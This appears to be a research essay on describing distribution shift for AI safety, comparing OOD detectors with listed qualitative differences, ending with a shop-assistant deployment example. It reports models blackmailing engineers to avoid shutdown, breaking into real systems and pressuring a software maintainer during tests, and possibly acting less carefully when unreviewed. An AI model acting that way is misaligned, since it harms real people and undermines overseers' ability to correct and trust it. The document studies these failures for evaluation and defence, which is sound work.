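Research results also need a qualitative description of the shifts they cover. Farquhar and Gal (2022), in *What 'Out-of-Distribution' Is and Is Not*, criticise the standard definition, under which any difference between distributions makes data OOD. They worry that people will mistake progress in limited cases for progress on OOD data in general. They distinguish four types of OOD data: transformed, related, complement and synthetic distributions. Blurred copies of the training photographs would be an example of a transformed distribution, and photographs of anything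 except the training classes would be an example of a complement. They also provide a template for stating which shifts a study covers. Researchers using it could not describe a detector simply as robust to OOD data because it passed every test on blurred photographs.

### Similar training data and dissimilar training data

Anthropic's attempts to correct its Claude models provide some evidence on which differences from the training data affect a language model's behavior. Its Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed engineers in fictional scenarios to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) mainly blame a gap in the safety training, which consisted largely of ordinary chats and contained no examples of a model using tools on its own. They gave Claude Sonnet 4 several kinds of extra training and measured how often it misbehaved in three scenarios: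 blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

| Extra training data | Amount, in tokens | Misbehaviour rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Scenarios like the test, in which the assistant behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with replies that reason about ethics | About 30 million | 3% |
| The same, with more examples | 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

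The advice data looks much less like the test, because the user faces the dilemma instead of the AI and the assistant only gives advice. Yet it worked as well as a dataset 28 times the size that resembled the test, and the model trained on it also did best overall on a broader automated audit. Training on scenarios like the test improved the test result without reducing misbehaviour on separate audits. Kutasov and colleagues point out that this is risky, because the test no longer reveals the problem even though most of it remains.

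So similarity to the test was a poor guide to which training data would help. But nobody measured a distance here, and a list of differences might not have done better. A developer who wrote down "the user has the dilemma" and "no tools" might well have predicted that the advice data would transfer badly. The quality of the replies mattered more. In the last step of preparing the data, Claude rewrote each reply to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why. Without this step, the misbehaviour rate was 19%, although the situations were the same.

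Another experiment by Kutasov and colleagues supports the first premise more directly. In a scenario about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the prompt gave the AI a name other than Claude. They suspect that a different name partly detaches the model from the character that safety training gave it. Changing a name alters very little of a long prompt, so a developer would have no reason to expect a general-purpose distance score to change much.

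Identifying a feature that the training data lacks can also suggest an easy fix. When the researchers added tool descriptions and more varied instructions to ordinary safety training, the model improved faster on the scenarios, by a small but significant margin. The tools were never useful for the task, so the model was still only chatting.

### Simulated targets and real ones

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during cybersecurity exercises. The models were told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. Nobody measured how far these exercises were from the training data, so the incidents can only illustrate a difference in kind. An attack on a real server harms somebody, even though the server can return almost the same text as a simulated one.

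Anthropic had never run a cybersecurity exercise that gave mixed signals about whether the setting was real and also had no permitted solution. Its description of this gap in its earlier testing was specific enough to build a new test from. In a replication of one incident, Claude Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models about 30% of the time.

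Different features governed behaviour in different models. Claude Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. When Anthropic reran parts of the episode with clues that the attack was unauthorised, Opus 4.7 attacked significantly less often. Stronger signs that the setting was real made little difference to Mythos 5's actions, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

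A separate incident occurred in July 2026, while the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing agents with open internet access and some safety filters disabled, according to its *Incident Report*. Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. AISI later replayed the episode from a summary of the model's earlier work. According to The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*, the researchers repeatedly edited this summary to make clear that the target was a real person unconnected with the test, but the attack rate did not fall. The model would still attack after agreeing, when asked, that doing so was harmful.

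Kumari, in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, reports that in Anthropic's own replays from the same starting point, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of runs and three other models did so in 0 to 13%. Nobody could have predicted both results from a description of the situation alone, whether in words or numbers.

Stating that the target was real did not change how often Mythos 5 attacked, although most people would list that first among the differences between an exercise and an actual attack. This suggests that it is hard to guess from the outside which features a model responds to. The difference still belongs on the list, because it determines how much harm the same action does. The replay is also an example of how to use a named difference. AISI changed one feature, kept the rest of the situation fixed and counted the attacks. The researchers could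 not have learned which feature to change from a high novelty score.

### Objections

**Nobody knows the relevant dimensions.** A language model may divide up the world differently from its developers. Suppose a developer rewards honesty only when somebody can check the answer. The model could learn to be honest in general or only when someone can check, and it would behave the same way in training in either case. The model may therefore split what the developer treats as one dimension, honesty, into two.

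Experiments like AISI's can answer part of this objection because they show whether a named feature affects behaviour, but they can't find features that nobody has thought to vary. I have found no reply that removes this difficulty, and the Mythos 5 replay makes it look more serious.

Picturing the training data as an island, with gaps as lakes and partly enclosed regions as bays, works in two dimensions but is misleading in hundreds. Suppose the training data covers 90% of new cases on each of several independent features. With two features, it covers 81% of cases on both. With 100 features, it covers 0.9¹⁰⁰ of cases on all of them, or about 0.003%. Almost every new case is then outside the training data on at least one feature, so being outside on one is no longer unusual.

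One reply is that the categories are meant only for the few features that matter. With five such features, the training data would cover 59% of cases on all five, and the categories would be informative again. But this reply requires knowing which five features matter, so it depends on how well the first objection can be answered.

**A qualitative judgement has no threshold, and people can fit it to the facts afterwards.** An engineer can set a score's threshold to flag 1% of ordinary inputs, but the judgement that an input is "outside on one crucial dimension" comes with no such error rate. And since any two situations differ in many ways, someone can always find a difference to blame after a failure. Anthropic's description of its testing gap is open to this objection because it came after the incidents.

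The remedy is to write the list before deployment, with a prediction for each item. Farquhar and Gal's template would similarly require researchers to state the scope of a result before anyone relies on it. Predictions can be shown to be wrong, although they don't provide a false positive rate.

**Developers can also measure a difference once they have named it.** They can count how many training conversations involve tools, or have a judge model count those with some other property, as MOOD's developers did. A qualitative distance could therefore be seen as only a preliminary version of a better quantitative one. That seems right for many differences, and it is compatible with the case for qualitative distances, which is about what to do first. But it does count against the stronger view that numbers have no place in safety decisions.

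### Separate scales for separate differences

Several researchers have taken this middle position. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Long, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) compares the problem to the sorites paradox. There is no clear point at which an image becomes OOD, just as there is no clear point at which a heap of sand stops being a heap when someone removes its grains one at a time. The paper therefore grades images on two scales, one for semantic shift and one for covariate shift.

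They start with the features of CLIP, a model trained to give an image and its caption similar features. They wrote captions that combine an object with a style, then learned a rotation of the features. After the rotation, a new object should mainly change the first half of the numbers and a new style the second half. CLIP's images and captions share a feature space, so the same rotation splits the features of an image *x* into *x*_sem and *x*_cov. The two shifts are

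D_sem(*x*) = min over training images *t* of d(*x*_sem, *t*_sem)

D_cov(*x*) = min over training images *t* of d(*x*_cov, *t*_cov)

where d is one minus the cosine of the angle between two vectors. Each is a directed Hausdorff distance from a single input to the training set, computed from half of the features. (In practice they used the tenth-nearest image, to reduce noise.) With eight levels on each scale, they sorted 11.6 million photographs into 64 groups.

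The split is good but imperfect. CLIP classified 67.5% of ImageNet test images correctly with only the semantic half, compared with 70.1% with both halves. With only the covariate half, it classified 7.3% correctly. Guessing among a thousand classes would give 0.1%, so the covariate half still contains some information about the object.

Long and colleagues then tested ordinary detectors on each group, first with photographs and then with generated pictures in strong styles such as papercut. The table shows the average change in AUROC with each additional level of shift.

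| Detector | Semantic, photographs | Covariate, photographs | Semantic, generated | Covariate, generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax baseline | +0.056 | −0.020 | +0.023 | +0.002 |
| Mahalanobis | +0.035 | −0.020 | +0.027 | +0.029 |
| *k*-th neighbour | +0.066 | −0.022 | +0.033 | +0.017 |

An unusual style made photographs slightly harder to detect as OOD, but it generally made generated pictures easier to detect. For Mahalanobis distance, a step in style had about as much effect on the generated pictures as a step in subject, though the comparison is rough because the steps on the two scales aren't necessarily the same size. A high Mahalanobis score on such a picture could therefore come from a new object, a new style or both. The two scales are also hard to separate in real photographs, since 88% of those at the highest covariate level were also at the highest semantic level.

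*Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* proposes DISC, a method that describes each image with many numbers instead of one. It adds noise to an image at several strengths, has a diffusion model remove it, and compares each noisy version with the cleaned one. The comparisons cover pixels, visual structure and texture, and the texture comparison is a KL divergence between two histograms. A classifier given all these numbers identified the kind of novelty 71% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 62% on ImageNet, compared with 50% and 19% when given only the Mahalanobis distance.

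On CIFAR-10, a classifier given ten ordinary OOD scores as separate numbers also reached 71%, so much of the benefit there came from not merging the scores. On ImageNet, a classifier given the ten scores reached only 34%. In both cases, the classifier had trained on examples of every kind of input it had to recognise, and a developer will not have examples of a kind nobody anticipated.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (2025) classifies tests of step-by-step reasoning in language models by how they differ from the training data. In one task, the first operation turns APPL into NCCY by moving each letter 13 places along the alphabet, and the second turns NCCY into CCYN by moving the first letter to the end. A test is in-distribution if the model trained on the same operations, and fully out-of-distribution (OOD) if it trained on none of them. In between are compositional and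 partially OOD tests, where some or all of the parts are familiar but the combination is new. The researchers could label each test precisely because they controlled the training examples. For a commercial model trained on trillions of words, somebody would have to search the training data for every part and every combination.

### One deployment described in two ways

Suppose a shop's AI assistant has answered customers in English, with staff approving every refund. The shop now wants the assistant to serve customers in Swahili and to issue refunds itself through a function call, with no human review of refunds below $200.

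Suppose the shop uses a Mahalanobis detector with 768 features. Ordinary conversations then have an average squared distance of 768, and the 1% threshold is 862. The new conversations average 1,500. The developer learns that the deployment is very unfamiliar and can reasonably delay it or send the flagged conversations to staff. But nearly all the new conversations are above the threshold, so staff would have to review almost all of them.

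Now suppose that 700 of the extra 732 come from the language, 30 from the refund calls and 2 from the notice that nobody will review them. The developer sees only the total. The obvious fix, which worked on MOOD, is to add some harmless Swahili conversations to the detector's reference data. If that removes the language term completely, the average falls to 800 and more than nine in ten conversations pass. The score is then close to normal, even though the assistant can still pay out money without review.

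A list of the differences leads to separate decisions.

| Difference | What might go wrong | Test before launch | Possible decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili instead of English | The assistant misunderstands customers or shop policy | Swahili speakers grade a sample of conversations | Launch in English first |
| The assistant issues refunds | A mistake costs money at once | Run it on a copy of the payment system | Cap the amount per customer |
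| Nobody reviews small refunds | Mistakes go unnoticed, or the assistant becomes less careful | Repeat the same conversations with and without a notice of review | Keep reviewing a random sample |

If wrongful refunds rise from 2 in 500 with the notice to 15 in 500 without it, the shop should keep the reviewer, even though the notice adds only 2 to the squared distance. Equal rates would be less reassuring than they look, because the assistant may not believe the notice. For example, Mythos 5 kept reasoning that its targets were simulated after AISI had supplied evidence that they were real.

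The developer should also test the differences together, since Anthropic's untested case was a combination. Three differences that are each present or absent give eight combinations, few enough to test them all. Ten give 1,024, so the developer would have to start with the combinations where a mistake is hardest to undo.

The detector is still worth running after launch. If fraudsters start pasting forged receipts in a format the shop has never seen, the list won't cover them, but the score may rise. Staff can then read the flagged conversations, work out what is new and add it to the list.
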